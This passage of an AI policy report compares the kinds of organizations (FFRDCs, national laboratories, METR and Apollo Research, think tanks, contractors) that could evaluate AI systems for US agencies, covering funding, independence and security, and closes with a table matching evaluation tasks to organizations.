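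Shared views may be a greater risk than any single friendship. Many people in these groups came to the field through the same research communities and worry about the same catastrophes. Their organizations also publish together, as when the Federation of American Scientists published the IAPS memo on assurance research. An official shouldn't count endorsements from five such groups as five independent opinions. This concern also applies to GovAI, whose founder, Allan Dafoe, went on to work at Google DeepMind.

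Defenders of philanthropic funding usually reply that it pays for neglected subjects, and the evidence on misalignment supports them. METR could review four companies' internal agents without an order from any agency, and a contractor would have had difficulty finding a customer for that review. But everyday harms can get less attention, because a donor worried about a global catastrophe may have little interest in 2,000 wrongly denied disability claims.

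Private groups also have to protect the information companies share with them. In August 2026 METR reported two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first, and later probed METR's public systems in the second. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but an agency with classified questions would still have good reason to prefer a cleared facility.

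### Which kind of organization suits which task

An agency can use more than one kind of organization to assess the same system. For example, an agency adding a new frontier model to its benefits assistant could read METR's review of the model, ask MITRE to test the assistant on real claims, and pay a contractor to rerun the tests after each update.

| Task | Best choice | Why | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
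| Decide whether an agency's AI system is good enough to use | An FFRDC with a suitable mission, such as one of MITRE's | It can see agency data and sells no rival product | Whether the agency will accept a bad result |
| Test an AI-enabled weapon or drone | The Applied Physics Laboratory or a defense FFRDC | It has military knowledge, simulators and test equipment | Whether the same organization built part of the system |
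| Test what a model knows about nuclear weapons | A national laboratory | Its cleared physicists can grade the answers | Whether the developer learns enough to fix the problem |
| Compare models with a classified cyber benchmark | An FFRDC with cleared testers | It has secure equipment and doesn't need developers' money | Whether its sponsor benefits from a particular answer |
| Look for misaligned behavior inside an AI company | METR, Apollo Research or a similar evaluator | It has the relevant experience and can publish its main conclusions | Who approved the staff, the access and the redactions |
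| Criticize a federal policy quickly and publicly | IAPS or GovAI | No sponsoring agency has to approve the work | Who the donors are, and whether other critics share them |
| Study a long-term strategic question | RAND | It can do both classified and public research | Which unit did the work and who paid for it |
| Rerun routine tests after every update | A commercial contractor | It can supply staff and software quickly | Whether it sells the system, and who holds the test data |
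| Give the public regular safety reports on competing models | CAISSI, if it resumes publishing, or accredited auditors | One organization could apply the same tests to every developer | Whether politicians or developers can hold back a report |
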